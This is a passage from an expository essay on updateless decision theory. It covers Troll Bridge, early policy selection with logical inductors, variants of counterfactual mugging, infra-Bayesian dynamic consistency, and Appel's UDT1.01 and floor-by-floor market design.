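6. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove the statement without assuming anything.

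Once the inductor finds this proof, the agent crosses only when it explores. The troll blows up the bridge each time the agent crosses, so the agent never learns from experience that it has made a mistake.

Making f grow more slowly doesn't solve Troll Bridge. In the mugging, the digits can keep getting harder to predict, so the early inductor may never be able to predict them, but a single proof covers Troll Bridge for every large n. If the inductor needs 5,000 steps to find that proof, an agent that uses the logarithm as f will stop crossing when n reaches about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰. Only an f that stops growing could avoid the proof forever, and the agent's choice of policy would then stop improving too.

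Demski's introduction to the problem, *Troll Bridge* (2019), credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. It also covers an agent that uses a logical inductor to choose actions directly. That agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting its reward every round, until it finds the proof and stops crossing.

A commenter thought stopping might be reasonable. In one version, the agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing is good, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent's logic is inconsistent. A consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that finds a proof that crossing is safe has reason to think its logic is inconsistent. Demski accepted that this isn't obviously wrong, but compared it to rejecting a chess move because only a mad player would make it, even though a player has to work out where a move leads before judging it mad.

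Demski's case is stronger for an agent that uses probabilities. Such an agent should be able to accept a small risk that its logic is inconsistent in exchange for a large reward. But the proof makes the agent certain that crossing is bad, whatever the stakes, so it would turn down a gain of 10 even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001. Agents that learn by trial and error and don't reason about proofs can also fail to cross if the troll punishes exploration. However, they do cross if they start out confident enough that crossing is good, while an agent that finds the proof stops crossing whatever it believed at first.

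Demski hadn't checked the proof sketch for early selection in detail, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted it. Christiano asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial money in the market wanted the agent to cross. Demski replied that a proof against crossing would bankrupt that trader at once, at least if the inductor sets the price of every proved sentence directly to $1.

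Appel took up Christiano's question in *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) and found that the standard inductor can probably fail too. A trader that bets on a proved sentence can't lose in any open world, so the usual budget rule doesn't limit the bet. A trader can therefore wait for a proof that crossing is bad, bet an enormous sum that it is, and overwhelm any traders betting the other way. The agent then doesn't cross, as step 2 of the argument requires.

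Appel's repair limits each trader's bets according to how much money it has. A rich trader can then keep buying shares in "crossing will succeed" whenever they get too cheap, so the agent keeps crossing even if a proof against crossing appears. This breaks step 2 and therefore the rest of the argument. The modified market isn't strictly a logical inductor, because some traders can exploit it with rapidly growing bets on sentences that already have proofs. But Appel found that it keeps all the good properties that Garrabrant and colleagues proved. The repair also relies on an unproved conjecture that the rich trader will almost certainly not run out of money.

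Demski objected in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that this rewards an agent for taking proofs less seriously. Making its beliefs more accurate would make its decisions worse, and the theory gives no reason for it to be lax about this one proof. Demski would rather separate the agent's estimate of what crossing would lead to from its ordinary conditional beliefs, so that a proof about crossing doesn't automatically change the estimate. But Demski said none of these proposals would deal with counterfactual mugging.

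Real agents may never meet such a troll, and Demski acknowledged that the problem might be too hard. The result is still serious for early selection, because the agent gets worse at a simple choice as it learns more mathematics.

### How early the agent should choose

Demski called early selection "just a dirty trick", mainly because the method doesn't specify which f to use. The agent has to choose after its beliefs have become sensible and before it learns whatever it should be updateless about. Demski's results hold only in the long run, so they don't show whether any particular agent has chosen at a good time.

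In a 2019 follow-up, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski pointed out that the agent doesn't have to settle everything at step f(n), because it can choose a policy of thinking longer and then choosing again. That makes the method similar to UDT2, in which the agent picks the next program to run. But the agent won't see any reason to wait unless its early beliefs at least reflect how unreliable they are, which logical induction doesn't guarantee.

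The commenter who had modelled the mugging with short and medium-length proofs suggested a simpler approach, in which the agent spends a small, fixed amount of time choosing a successor program and then runs it. Demski again objected that the agent's early beliefs might be so bad that it would choose a terrible successor. A fixed time limit makes this problem worse, because any computing power the agent gets later can't improve the choice.

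Early selection also commits the agent to the policy it chose. A policy might use the later inductor to predict what a better policy would do and then copy it, but the agent may not choose such a policy based on its early beliefs. Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without coming to regret how it decides, and doubted that this method would produce one.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) shows how an agent with a fixed prior can keep losing money. An agent pays Omega after a coin toss. A week later, Omega makes the same offer, based on the same toss. The agent's prior still gives each side of the coin a probability of ½, so paying looks as good as it did the first time. If Omega returns every week for a year and the agent pays $10 each time, it loses $520.

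Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, suggested adding a level. The agent would run its inductor to f(f(n)), use those beliefs to decide how to use its beliefs at f(n), and then use those to decide what to do with its beliefs at n. In the √n example, the agent refused to pay because it had already calculated the digit by step 1,024. With another level, it would first choose at step 32, before it had calculated the digit, and could instruct its later self to pay Omega but otherwise use its own judgement.

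This rescues the example, but the final choice now depends on an inductor that has run for only 32 steps. Martín Soto, who has also worked on updatelessness, agreed that extra levels can help in particular cases, but argued that the basic trade-off remains because they protect the agent from learning too much only by making it rely more on earlier, sillier beliefs. He thinks no general solution is possible. Early beliefs are chaotic because the agent hasn't learned enough, so nobody can say how much it should learn without already knowing which information matters. A certain f or number of levels might still work well for the problems that agents actually meet.

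Demski replied to Ngo that a designer should start from human intuitions about what an agent should be updateless about. An agent that ignores too much information could hand control of itself to beings that its makers don't believe exist, while one that ignores too little could miss chances to cooperate with agents that reason as it does.

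## Which new information an updateless agent should still use

An agent can be updateless about Omega's coin and still learn from almost everything else. Appel's *Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) gives a condition under which an agent facing a mugging should gather more information before choosing its policy.

### A clue to how the coin will fall

In Appel's example, Omega uses a random bit as its coin. If the bit is 0, Omega asks the agent for $1. If it is 1, Omega gives the agent $2, but only if the agent would have paid on a 0. The agent can first look at a clue, a second bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability and matches Omega's bit 75% of the time.

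An agent that ignores the clue and always pays can expect:

½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50

An agent that looks can decide separately for each value of the clue:

Paying when the clue is 1: 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25

Paying when the clue is 0: 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25

It should therefore pay only when the clue is 1, which earns it $1.25 half the time and nothing otherwise, or $0.625 on average.

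This assumes that Omega leaves the clue alone. When Omega's bit is 1 and Omega works out what the agent would have done on a 0, it has to imagine the agent seeing the same clue as in reality. Suppose Omega always imagines a clue of 0 instead. The policies then compare very differently:

| Policy | Omega keeps the real clue | Omega always imagines a clue of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $0.50 | $0.50 |
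| Pay only if the clue is 1 | $0.625 | −$0.125 |
| Pay only if the clue is 0 | −$0.125 | $0.625 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

In the right-hand column, the best policy is to pay only after a clue of 0, since that is the only response Omega checks. But an agent that looks at the clue before choosing won't adopt this policy. If it sees a 0, it thinks it will probably have to pay, so it refuses. If it sees a 1, nothing it does can affect the prize, so it also refuses and ends up with nothing. In this case, Appel advises choosing a policy before looking.

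When Omega does keep the clue, looking at it can never lower the agent's expected payoff. To prove this in general, let x be the information on offer and y be whatever Omega's offer depends on. Let π be a rule for responding to each possible y, and let R(π, y) be the payoff. Omega may imagine a different y but never a different x, so the payoff depends only on y and on the rule the agent uses after learning x. That rule is then worth:

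V(π, x) = E[ R(π, y) | x ]

Let π* be the best rule for an agent that doesn't learn x. An agent that does learn x can still use π*, so the best rule for that x is worth at least V(π*, x). This is true of every x, so it is also true on average:

average over x of [ max over π of V(π, x) ] ≥ average over x of V(π*, x)

The left side is the payoff an agent can expect if it looks, and the right side is the payoff it can expect if it doesn't. In the example, these are $0.625 and $0.50. The two sides would be equal if the clue matched Omega's bit only 60% of the time, because paying would be worth $0.20 even after a clue of 0. The agent would then always pay and would gain nothing by looking.

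This is the usual proof that free information never has negative value, applied to rules for responding to y instead of single actions. It also assumes that nobody treats the agent differently for having looked, which can fail when the agent has rivals.

Appel points out that the proof uses classical probability, so it doesn't strictly apply to a logical inductor. But he relies on the proof when he advises agents to use every mathematical fact that Omega's imagined case preserves. This advice is sensible if the agent knows which facts those are, but it may not know this when the case involves a digit of pi, given Appel's own argument about traders.

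### A coin of unknown bias

Demski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a version of the mugging with the usual $10 and $100 stakes. Omega's coin is biased, and the agent considers every bias equally likely. Before the toss that counts, Omega lets the agent watch some demonstration tosses.

Suppose the agent sees ten tosses, all heads. If every bias was equally likely at first, the probability of heads on the next toss after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 11/12. Whether the agent should pay if the final toss is also heads depends on how Omega decides whether to give the reward when the final toss is tails.

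In one version, Omega considers only what the agent would have done after the demonstration it actually saw. If p is the probability of heads after that demonstration, a policy of paying is worth:

$100 × (1 − p) − $10 × p = 100 − 110p dollars

The expected value of paying is positive when p is below 10/11, or about 91%. After ten heads in a row, p is slightly above that and paying is worth −83 cents, so the agent should refuse. After nine heads in a row, p would be exactly 10/11 and the agent would be indifferent.

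In the other version, Omega averages over every demonstration the agent might have seen. Let q be the overall chance that the agent pays when the final toss is heads. If the final toss is tails, Omega gives the $100 with probability q. The average bias is even, so heads and tails each have a prior probability of ½, and the policy is worth:

½ × $100 × q − ½ × $10 × q = 45q dollars

The agent should therefore make q as large as possible by paying whatever it has seen, including ten heads in a row.

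If Omega keeps the demonstration, a policy of refusing only after ten heads is worth about 8 cents more than always paying, because ten heads are rare and refusing then saves only 83 cents. If Omega averages instead, a sixth of the games that end in heads begin with ten heads. Refusing in those games lowers q to 5/6 and the policy's value to $37.50, which is $7.50 less than always paying.

### When an updateless agent acts as if it had updated

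UDT 1.1 gives the right answer in both versions without any special rule about evidence. To explain why, Demski and colleagues split an expected utility into branches, one for each observation o the agent might make. Let φ stand for "I do a on observing o₁". Then:

E[ u | φ ] = sum over o of P(o | φ) × E[ u | φ, o ]

Suppose φ has no effect on how likely each branch is, or on the expected utility of any branch except o₁. Then only the term for o₁ can depend on the action a, so the agent can compare its actions by E[ u | φ, o₁ ] alone, just as an agent that had updated on o₁ would.

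If Omega keeps the demonstration, paying after ten heads changes nothing in the branches where the agent saw other tosses, so the agent acts as if it had updated on the ten heads. If Omega averages, paying after ten heads makes the $100 more likely in all the other branches too, so the terms for those branches are no longer constant. The agent's choice can also change the probabilities of the branches. For example, when a creator runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers, the agent's choice affects whether it ever reaches the branch where it has to plant them.

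Most everyday choices don't affect other branches. An updateless agent that sees rain will take an umbrella to stay dry, because taking one when it rains doesn't affect the branches where the sky is clear.

Demski and colleagues want an agent that is uncertain about mathematics to work in the same way. If it acted as if it had updated on its calculations except where it had a good reason not to, a terrible prior would do much less harm. They don't yet know how to achieve this. One obstacle is that the formula uses the prior to judge whether an action affects other branches. After only 20 steps, an inductor's beliefs might include the absurd claim that taking an umbrella in the rain ruins it in every dry branch, and an agent that relied on those beliefs would go out in the rain without one.

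### Why there is no clear line for mathematics

The harm a bad prior can do also depends on who gains from being updateless. In an all-upside problem such as Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent only has to recognise that one strategy is better than another, so its early probabilities hardly matter. Demski described such cases as "updatelessness without uncertainty". In a mixed-upside problem such as counterfactual mugging, the prior determines whether paying is a good trade.

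According to *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a decision theory can handle all-upside problems without handling mixed-upside ones, as an earlier proposal called asymptotic decision theory did. Early policy selection handles both to some extent. Demski thought it might be better to combine two mechanisms, one with strong guarantees for all-upside problems and one with weaker guarantees for the rest.

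Demski has doubts about mixed-upside problems because it is hard to decide how much mathematics the agent should ignore. What to ignore is obvious for a coin but not for mathematics, which Demski illustrates by imagining an Omega that asks whether a large pseudorandom number is prime.

Suppose the number has 20 digits. If it is composite, Omega asks for $10. If it is prime, Omega gives the agent $100, provided that the agent would have paid had it been composite. About 2.2% of 20-digit numbers are prime, but the probability rises each time the agent finds that a small number doesn't divide this one:

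| What the agent has ruled out as divisors | Probability that the number is prime | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2.2% | −$7.57 |
| 2 | 4.4% | −$5.14 |
| 2 and 3 | 6.6% | −$2.72 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 8.3% | −$0.89 |
| 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 9.7% | $0.62 |

An agent that stops after testing 5 will refuse, and one that stops after testing 7 will pay. If the agent continues and finds that 13 divides the number, it will want to refuse again. Each step is a similar small piece of arithmetic, so no step stands out as the one where the agent should stop learning and choose its policy.

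Appel's condition helps a little. A composite number can pass all four of these tests, so Omega can imagine that the number is composite without changing the test results, and the agent loses nothing by using them. But Omega can't imagine that the number is composite while keeping a full proof that it is prime. The agent would need to know at what point, between dividing by 7 and finding that proof, the imagined case has to differ from what the agent knows.

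A commenter objected to setting mixed-upside problems aside, arguing that an AI would soon abandon any theory that told it to refuse to pay, so studying such theories is a waste of time. Demski replied that updatelessness as originally conceived may be incompatible with uncertainty about mathematics. An agent might then have to be reflectively consistent without being fully updateless in mixed-upside cases. If that also fails, researchers might have to give up reflective consistency and find another way to get what they wanted from it. The commenter's argument shows that an agent that refuses is unstable, but it doesn't establish how many primes an AI should try before accepting the offer.

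Another commenter suggested that the agent should base its uncertainty on Omega's. Suppose Omega says that it would have paid $100 if the second prime number had been 4. The agent would ask how Omega came to choose that statement and treat this process as the coin, instead of trying to forget that the second prime is 3. Demski objected that some offers are bad deals, and that an agent shouldn't give up $10 for the sake of $1 million in a world it considers incredibly unlikely just because Omega considered that world likely.

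Demski then partly conceded. If Omega edits a copy of the agent so that it believes in the unlikely world, the agent and its copy each control what the other gets, much as in a prisoner's dilemma, and both might benefit from paying. But an agent that expects Omega to collect nearly every time would still have no reason to cooperate. Demski called such an Omega "a cheapskate not worth dealing with". By then the commenter had also changed position and thought the agent probably shouldn't pay over the second prime unless Omega's editing was very dramatic.

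In a later essay, *coherent care*, Demski counts the need for a prior as a disadvantage of UDT. EDT requires only the agent's present state of mind and its options, and CDT requires those plus information about causes. UDT also requires a prior, and Demski considers which mathematical truths it should contain to be one of the main philosophical questions for UDT's supporters. Demski suggests storing the prior in the agent's state of mind alongside its current beliefs, so that the agent could revise the prior as it learned instead of fixing it forever.

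### An update that the earlier agent would accept

Another approach is to let the agent update, but only in ways its earlier self would accept. Economists call this requirement dynamic consistency, meaning that after the agent learns something, it must still prefer the choices it planned beforehand. Hanany and Klibanoff describe it as the main justification for Bayesian updating. In ordinary problems, a Bayesian who plans for every contingency and then updates will want to carry out the plan, but in the mugging, they will want to abandon it after seeing heads.

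Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and choice, has an update rule that leaves the agent's plan unchanged. Appel and Vanessa Kosoy (2020), in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, designed it for agents in a world too complex for them to describe fully. Such an agent considers a set of possible environments without assigning them probabilities. It judges a policy by its expected reward in the environment that is worst for that policy.

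In their example, the agent sees a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments:

| Environment | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| COPY | 1 for saying "heads", 0 for "tails" | 0 for saying "heads", 1 for "tails" |
| REVERSE HEADS | 0 for saying "heads", 1 for "tails" | 0.5 for either answer |

Before the toss, the best policy is to always say "tails". This earns 0.5 on average in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees an average of at least 0.5. Repeating the coin's result earns 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

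Now the coin lands heads. If the agent considers only what it can still earn, either answer could get it 1 or 0, depending on the environment. The worst case is 0 for both, so it is indifferent and may well say "heads", which would break its plan.

To avoid this, the agent has to remember what it would have earned had the coin landed tails. It was going to say "tails", which contributes ½ × 1 = 0.5 to its expected reward in COPY and ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. It adds these amounts to what it can earn now:

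| Answer after seeing heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + ½ × 1 = 1 | 0.25 + ½ × 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + ½ × 1 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as it planned. For each environment e, an agent that has observed h therefore keeps three things: the environment as it continues after h, the probability λ of reaching h at all, and the expected reward b from everything that could have happened instead. It then picks the action with the highest value of:

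minimum over e of ( λ × expected reward after h + b )

The agent only needs to know what it would have done in cases other than h, since b depends on that. It doesn't need to know in advance what it will do after h.

One could object that the agent, having seen heads, has no reason to care what its earlier self would think. The update doesn't refute this. It is a method for carrying out the earlier self's plan, which is useful if the earlier self had the power to enforce that plan or if a designer wants guarantees that hold from the start. The agent has less reason to follow the plan when the earlier self would trust its successor's judgement over its own, as it often would about mathematics.

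### Which earlier self the agent should listen to

In the coin example, the agent agrees with its earlier self about what the two environments are and what each answer earns. An agent that learns by calculating may instead change its mind about what its actions achieve in other branches. It then has many earlier selves who disagree, and it needs to decide which to follow.

Appel's *UDT1.01* (2024), a series of posts on updateless choice for agents with limited computing power, has the agent evaluate different effects of the same action using the beliefs of different selves. For each effect, the agent uses the beliefs of the most recent self that could still have committed to the action and hadn't yet seen the effect.

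For effects on the future, the agent uses everything it now knows. For effects on the past, it uses the beliefs of the earlier self that expected the later choice to affect its situation. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an agent standing in front of a full box would use its beliefs from before the predictor filled it. For effects on other branches, the agent uses the beliefs of the last self that didn't know which branch it would end up in. An agent that has seen Omega's coin land heads would use its beliefs from just before the toss.

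In the infra-Bayesian update, the effects on the future correspond to what happens after h, the effects on whether the agent reaches h correspond to λ, and the effects on other branches correspond to b.

The rule also gives both answers for the coin of unknown bias. If Omega keeps the demonstration, paying affects only a branch that separates at the final toss. The last self that didn't know how that toss would fall had already seen ten heads and would refuse. If Omega averages, paying also affects branches that separated during the demonstration. For those branches, the agent goes back to selves that hadn't seen the tosses where they separated, and it pays.

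Appel rejects the alternatives. The agent could follow a version of itself from another branch, but there may be no fact about what it would have believed if a digit of pi had been different, and that version couldn't bind it anyway. It can't follow its future self, because it doesn't have that self's beliefs yet. A more recent past self would already know how the coin fell and see no point in paying. A more distant one would rather commit later, when it knew more.

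The preference for waiting follows from the same reasoning as Appel's result about clues. If an agent chooses an action before learning x, it gets the best average it can with one action. If it chooses afterwards, it can pick a different action for each x:

max over a of E[ u(x, a) ] ≤ E[ max over a of u(x, a) ]

The agent should therefore leave a decision to its later self unless it has a specific reason to decide now. For example, it may expect its later self to misjudge an action's value, or committing early may have effects that choosing the same action later would not, as when an opponent can see commitments but can't predict later choices. Appel's algorithm includes a separate correction for these cases.

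Under this rule, the agent gives weight to its early self's wishes but doesn't always follow them, because it adds up all the effects. Appel compares this to a promise made with one life at stake, which a person might break if keeping it would destroy the world. An agent that discovers after the toss that it needs its last $10 for urgent medicine could likewise refuse to pay Omega. Early policy selection is less flexible, because it uses the same early beliefs for every effect of every policy.

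The rule's main weakness is that Appel could justify it only with assumptions he himself called "concerningly strong". He also couldn't make the algorithm work by plugging in a logical inductor. The formal version lets the agent plan for what it observes in the world, but not for what it calculates. Ideally, the agent in the logical mugging would use its beliefs from just before it worked out the digit, but this requires treating the calculation as something the agent observed at a particular time.

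### What counts as observing a calculation

A coin toss is clearly an observation. Before the toss, the agent can list the possible results and decide how to respond to each. Appel calls such observations plannable. The others are unplanned, meaning the agent reacts to them without having written down a response beforehand.

Much of what an agent learns by thinking is unplanned. For instance, to choose a policy about revealing secrets, it has to estimate how that policy would affect its expected utility. The estimate works like an observation, because the agent would have chosen differently if the estimate had been different. But the policy specifies only how to respond to events in the world, not how to respond to the estimate.

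The agent could also try to plan how to respond to its estimates, but it would then need to know how its response to one estimate affects the cases where it gets another. For example, if it might estimate an action's effect as 0.03 or as −0.02, it has to estimate how taking the action after seeing 0.03 would change its prospects in the world where it sees −0.02. It hasn't planned for this new estimate, and doing so would require still more estimates.

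Even without these extra layers, the agent would have too much to keep track of. Ten yes-or-no observations lead to 1,024 situations, and there are more than a million ways to pair one situation with another that it might affect. Appel reduces this by having the agent estimate only how an action in each situation changes its overall expected utility. For example, an agent can find that keeping secrets tends to benefit it without working out which situations the benefit comes from.

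Appel concludes that no agent can plan its response to everything. But he says that in any situation an agent can plan for, it should do at least as well as if it had committed in advance to an action that ignores its unplanned observations, because doing worse would mean its extra thinking had harmed it.

Demski and colleagues run into the same difficulty with logical inductors. Treating each theorem an inductor has learned as an observation would leave out the inferences it has had time to make. Its prices can also change without any new theorem, as when a trader finds a pattern. They therefore treat the agent's complete list of beliefs as the observation, so a policy specifies an action for every possible list of prices.

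To choose such a policy, the agent needs to know how likely each list is, because UDT averages over the belief states that the agent might reach. An ordinary logical inductor has no considered probability for any of these states. On any day, it prices only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that states all of those prices has to mention every priced sentence, so it is much longer than any of them.

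## Early beliefs that can answer later questions

Even an agent that plans only for ordinary observations needs far more beliefs than it could ever write down. Appel works out how many for an agent that acts n times and receives one of |O| possible observations after each action. It needs a plan for every string of fewer than n observations. There are roughly |O|ⁿ such strings, and the agent can pair each with any of |A| actions, so the number of policies is about:

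|A|^(|O|ⁿ)

With two actions, two observations and ten steps, the agent has one possible observation history at the first step, two at the second, four at the third, and so on up to 512 at the tenth. That makes 1,023 decision points and 2¹⁰²³ policies, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷. A computer that had checked a billion billion policies every second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10³⁵ of them.

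A cleverer search wouldn't help in general. For any policy, some possible environment rewards the agent for following exactly that policy in every conceivable situation and punishes any departure. In that environment, the agent couldn't learn which policy to follow by trying others.

A full description of the environment is just as unwieldy. The next observation may depend on the whole policy, so the description needs a probability for every combination of policy and decision point, which here means 1,023 × 2¹⁰²³ numbers. UDT 1.1 has all of them in its prior from the start. Appel objects that calling such an agent updateless hides how much information someone had to put into its prior. He compares it to a learner that allows for any rule connecting inputs to outputs, and so has to see nearly every input. A learner that allows for only a limited set of rules can learn from far fewer examples.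 He therefore limits the kinds of environment the agent might be in.

### How much one situation influences another

Appel's main assumption is that effects add up. The effect of an action in one situation on the chance of an observation in another must not depend on what the agent does anywhere else. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and two observations, also 0 and 1. The chance that a 1 comes next in situation h is then:

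P(1 follows h) = c + sum over g of m(g) × π(g)

Here g ranges over all decision points, π(g) is the probability that the agent takes action 1 at g, and c and m(g) are fixed numbers for h. If m(g) is 0.03, switching from action 0 to action 1 at g raises the chance of a 1 after h by 3 percentage points, and if m(g) is −0.03, switching lowers it by the same amount. Appel calls the absolute values of the numbers m(g) the influence measure of h.

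The description now needs one number for each combination of an action, a decision point and a situation that the action might affect, or about |A||O|²ⁿ numbers. In the ten-step example, that is 2 × 1,023 × 1,023, or about 2.1 million.

Many environments with predictors break this assumption. Appel handles them with a linear approximation around a guess at what the agent does by default. The effects of small changes to that default are very nearly additive.

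Even when the probabilities behave, the agent's utility may not. In one of Appel's examples, the agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if it catches the monster unprepared and 0 otherwise. The monster is prepared with probability p, which is the agent's own probability of fighting, so the agent can expect:

0.5 × (1 − p) + p × (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

This is highest at 9/16, when p is ¼. The slope, 0.5 − 2p, is positive below ¼ and negative above it. Appel's agent uses only the sign of the slope. It fights if its inductor gives it less than a ¼ chance of fighting, and otherwise takes the safe reward. The inductor's probability then settles close to ¼, and the agent fights about a quarter of the time. In the same way, the probability of a sentence about its own probability settles near the threshold in the sentence.

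An agent that changes its policy through small improvements can get stuck at a local optimum. In the button game, an agent that is three-quarters sure it is a red-presser would still move toward red, and would earn $5 instead of $10. Appel accepts this risk. He expects the problem to be uncommon when the agent can adjust its behavior in very many situations, and notes that neural networks train well by a similar method despite the same theoretical risk.

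Influence measures also help show whether an updateless agent will stay bound to its earliest and silliest ideas. Suppose the agent reaches a situation g to which its first self gave probability μ(g), and let m(g) be the influence its first self thought an action at g would have on the very first observation. If μ(g) is much larger than m(g), the ordinary consequences of the action matter most, and the agent can act on what it knows now. If m(g) is much larger, the agent will mostly serve its first self. For example, when μ(g) is 0.001, the agent is fairly free if m(g) is 0.0001 but not if it is 0.01.

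The environment that punishes every departure from one policy has a high influence everywhere. An agent whose prior gives that environment significant weight might follow the policy forever. Evidence can't change this, because the agent can always suppose that it is in a merely predicted branch and that disobeying would make things go badly at the start.

This can't happen everywhere if the sum above gives a proper probability for every policy. Suppose one policy takes action 1 wherever m(g) is positive and action 0 elsewhere, and a second policy always does the opposite. The probabilities of the same observation under these two policies differ by the sum of |m(g)|. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the influence on any one observation adds up to at most 1 over all decision points. The probabilities of the situations where influence exceeds probability must then add up to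 less than 1, so on average the agent defers to its first self less than once.

This result is reassuring, but an agent in circumstances its first self thought almost impossible may keep deferring to that self every time. The agent also has many later past selves, which have their own claims to its deference. Finally, the tangent approximation can produce "probabilities" below 0 or above 1, and the argument then fails.

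If each past self estimates only how an action would change its own expected utility, the description shrinks to about |A||O|ⁿ numbers, one for each action at each decision point, or 2,046 in the example. With 50 steps, the description would still need more than 2 quadrillion numbers. Grouping similar situations could reduce this much further, but Appel didn't know a principled way to do it.

An early self can't write down 2 quadrillion beliefs, almost none of which the agent will use. But UDT1.01 defers to past selves about some of an action's effects, so it needs a way to get their beliefs about situations they never considered.

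### Why an ordinary inductor can't answer

An ordinary inductor keeps its beliefs in a list that is short compared with the number of possible questions. Suppose it is predicting an endless string of bits. On day 1,000 it may have reasonable prices for the first few thousand bits and for some later ones that follow a simple pattern, such as bit 1,000,000. Its price for bit 738,201 may be uninformative because no trader has analyzed that bit.

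Questions about utility use up the list especially fast. Garrabrant and colleagues define an inductor's expectation of a quantity X, which lies between 0 and 1, as an average of n prices on day n:

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [ Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(X > (n − 1)/n) ]

On day 10, an inductor that assigns probability 1 to X being 0.35 sets the first four prices to $1 and the other six to $0, so its expectation is 0.4. The estimate gets finer each day but needs more prices. On day 1,000, the 2,046 questions in the ten-step example would need about two million prices.

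It is difficult for an agent to calculate a missing price only when it needs one, because a trader may base its order for one sentence on the price of any other. The algorithm therefore has to find all of a day's prices together. If traders could bet on infinitely many sentences, it would have to solve for infinitely many prices at once, which Appel points out is uncomputable.

Budgets are just as hard to track. An inductor can resist exploitation only because each trader has a limited amount to lose. *Market Logic I* describes a similar market, in which a trader that sells something it doesn't own must set aside enough money to cover the highest price that thing could reach. To enforce this rule, the market needs a record of everything the trader has promised. But a trader with a method for betting on any sentence the agent might ask about could risk one cent on each of a trillion sentences,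 and nobody would know it had staked $10 billion without going through all of them.

### How long an early self may think

A past self needs time to think about new questions, but with too much time it could work out facts it is supposed not to know. If an agent asks its day-20 self about a distant digit of pi and gives it long enough, the day-20 self will calculate the digit. The agent will then refuse to pay Omega, just as if it had consulted its present beliefs.

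But the early self must have some extra time, if only to read the question. Appel lets its thinking time grow in proportion to the question's length. The number one trillion has 13 digits and one quadrillion has 16, so the early self gets about a quarter more time for the quadrillionth digit than for the trillionth. By known methods, calculating the quadrillionth takes at least roughly a thousand times as long. Appel thinks a stricter limit would be unfair, since nobody can decide well without time to understand the problem. If he needed a day to understand a situation, he would want to be able to spend a week on his answer, but an agent that took a hundred years would worry him.

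In each of these cases, Omega asks for $10 because something is even, and would have rewarded a paying agent with $100 had it been odd:

| What Omega uses as its coin | What the early self can do in the time | Early probability of "odd" | Agent's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third digit of pi, counting the 3 at the front | Recall that it is 4 | 0 | Refuse |
| Trillionth digit of pi | Nothing useful | ½ | Pay |
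| The number 206,892,346 | Look at its last digit | 0 | Refuse |
| Billionth digit of pi, with "a billion" written as a billion 1s | Calculate the digit | 0 | Refuse |

The first two rows differ because of what the early self already knows. Someone who knows pi only as far as 3.14159 has reason to refuse to pay in games about those six digits, and to pay in games about later digits. They should still pay after memorising more of the later digits, because otherwise they would do worse in these games as they learned more.

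The third row deals with Dai's worry about an Omega that uses the parity of 0. The early self may never have thought about 206,892,346, but it can see that the number is even as soon as it hears it. It therefore has no reason to treat the parity as a coin flip, and the agent can be updateless about pi without being updateless about simple arithmetic.

The last row is stranger, because the agent would pay if Omega named the same digit briefly. Reading a billion 1s at one per second takes almost 32 years, which gives the early self time to work out the answer. Appel finds this useful, because a designer can give the early self longer to think by stating the question in more symbols than it needs. It is also a weakness, because Omega's notation shouldn't affect how much the agent ignores.

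Appel's rule also doesn't specify what multiple of the question's length to allow. In Demski's example, Omega asks whether a 20-digit number is prime. The agent should refuse if it knows only that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide the number, and should pay if it also knows that 7 doesn't. Testing for 2 and 5 requires only the last digit, testing for 3 takes one pass through the digits to add them up, and testing for 7 takes a second pass. An early self with time for one pass would refuse and one with time for two would pay, even though both limits are proportional to the question's length. The rule easily separates 206,892,346 from the trillionth digit of pi, but it can't settle a case this close.

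One reader objected that what matters is whether Omega had worked out the answer before making its offer, not the amount of calculation. Trust in Omega does matter, but even if Omega was honest and didn't know the answer, an early self that already knew the digit was even would have turned the bet down.

### A market with floors

Appel's redesigned market can price one sentence without pricing all the others. He describes it as Hilbert's Hotel, an imaginary hotel with infinitely many rooms, here spread over infinitely many floors. Each sentence has a room on the floor that matches its length, so a 20-symbol sentence is on floor 20. Each floor has finitely many rooms because there are finitely many sentences of each length.

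Each day, trading starts on the lowest floor and moves up. A trader betting on floor n on day m may use only prices from floor n or below, and only from day m or earlier. To price a sentence on floor 3 on day 2, the market therefore has to find six fixed points, one for each of floors 1, 2 and 3 on each of the two days, starting with floor 1 on day 1. In general, the prices available to a trader on floor n on day m come from n × m fixed points of finite size.

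Traders carry their money up the hotel. Suppose a trader takes $8 from the bank on the ground floor up to floor 1. It spends $2 on bets there, leaves $1 to pick up the next day, and carries $5 up to floor 2. If it left $1 on floor 2 the day before, it now has $6 to spend there. The trader can't spend more on a floor than it has there, so the market can check its budget floor by floor without knowing what it will do higher up.

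When a proof of a sentence arrives, the bank computes how many shares of it the trader bought, which again takes only finitely many fixed points, and pays out the winnings on the ground floor the next day. Winnings from a high floor can therefore change later prices on lower ones, so the market may also have to solve for some higher floors on earlier days, but only finitely many. A trader can use these payouts to bring money back down by buying shares of a long but obviously true sentence for $1 each. The bank returns the money once it finds the proof.

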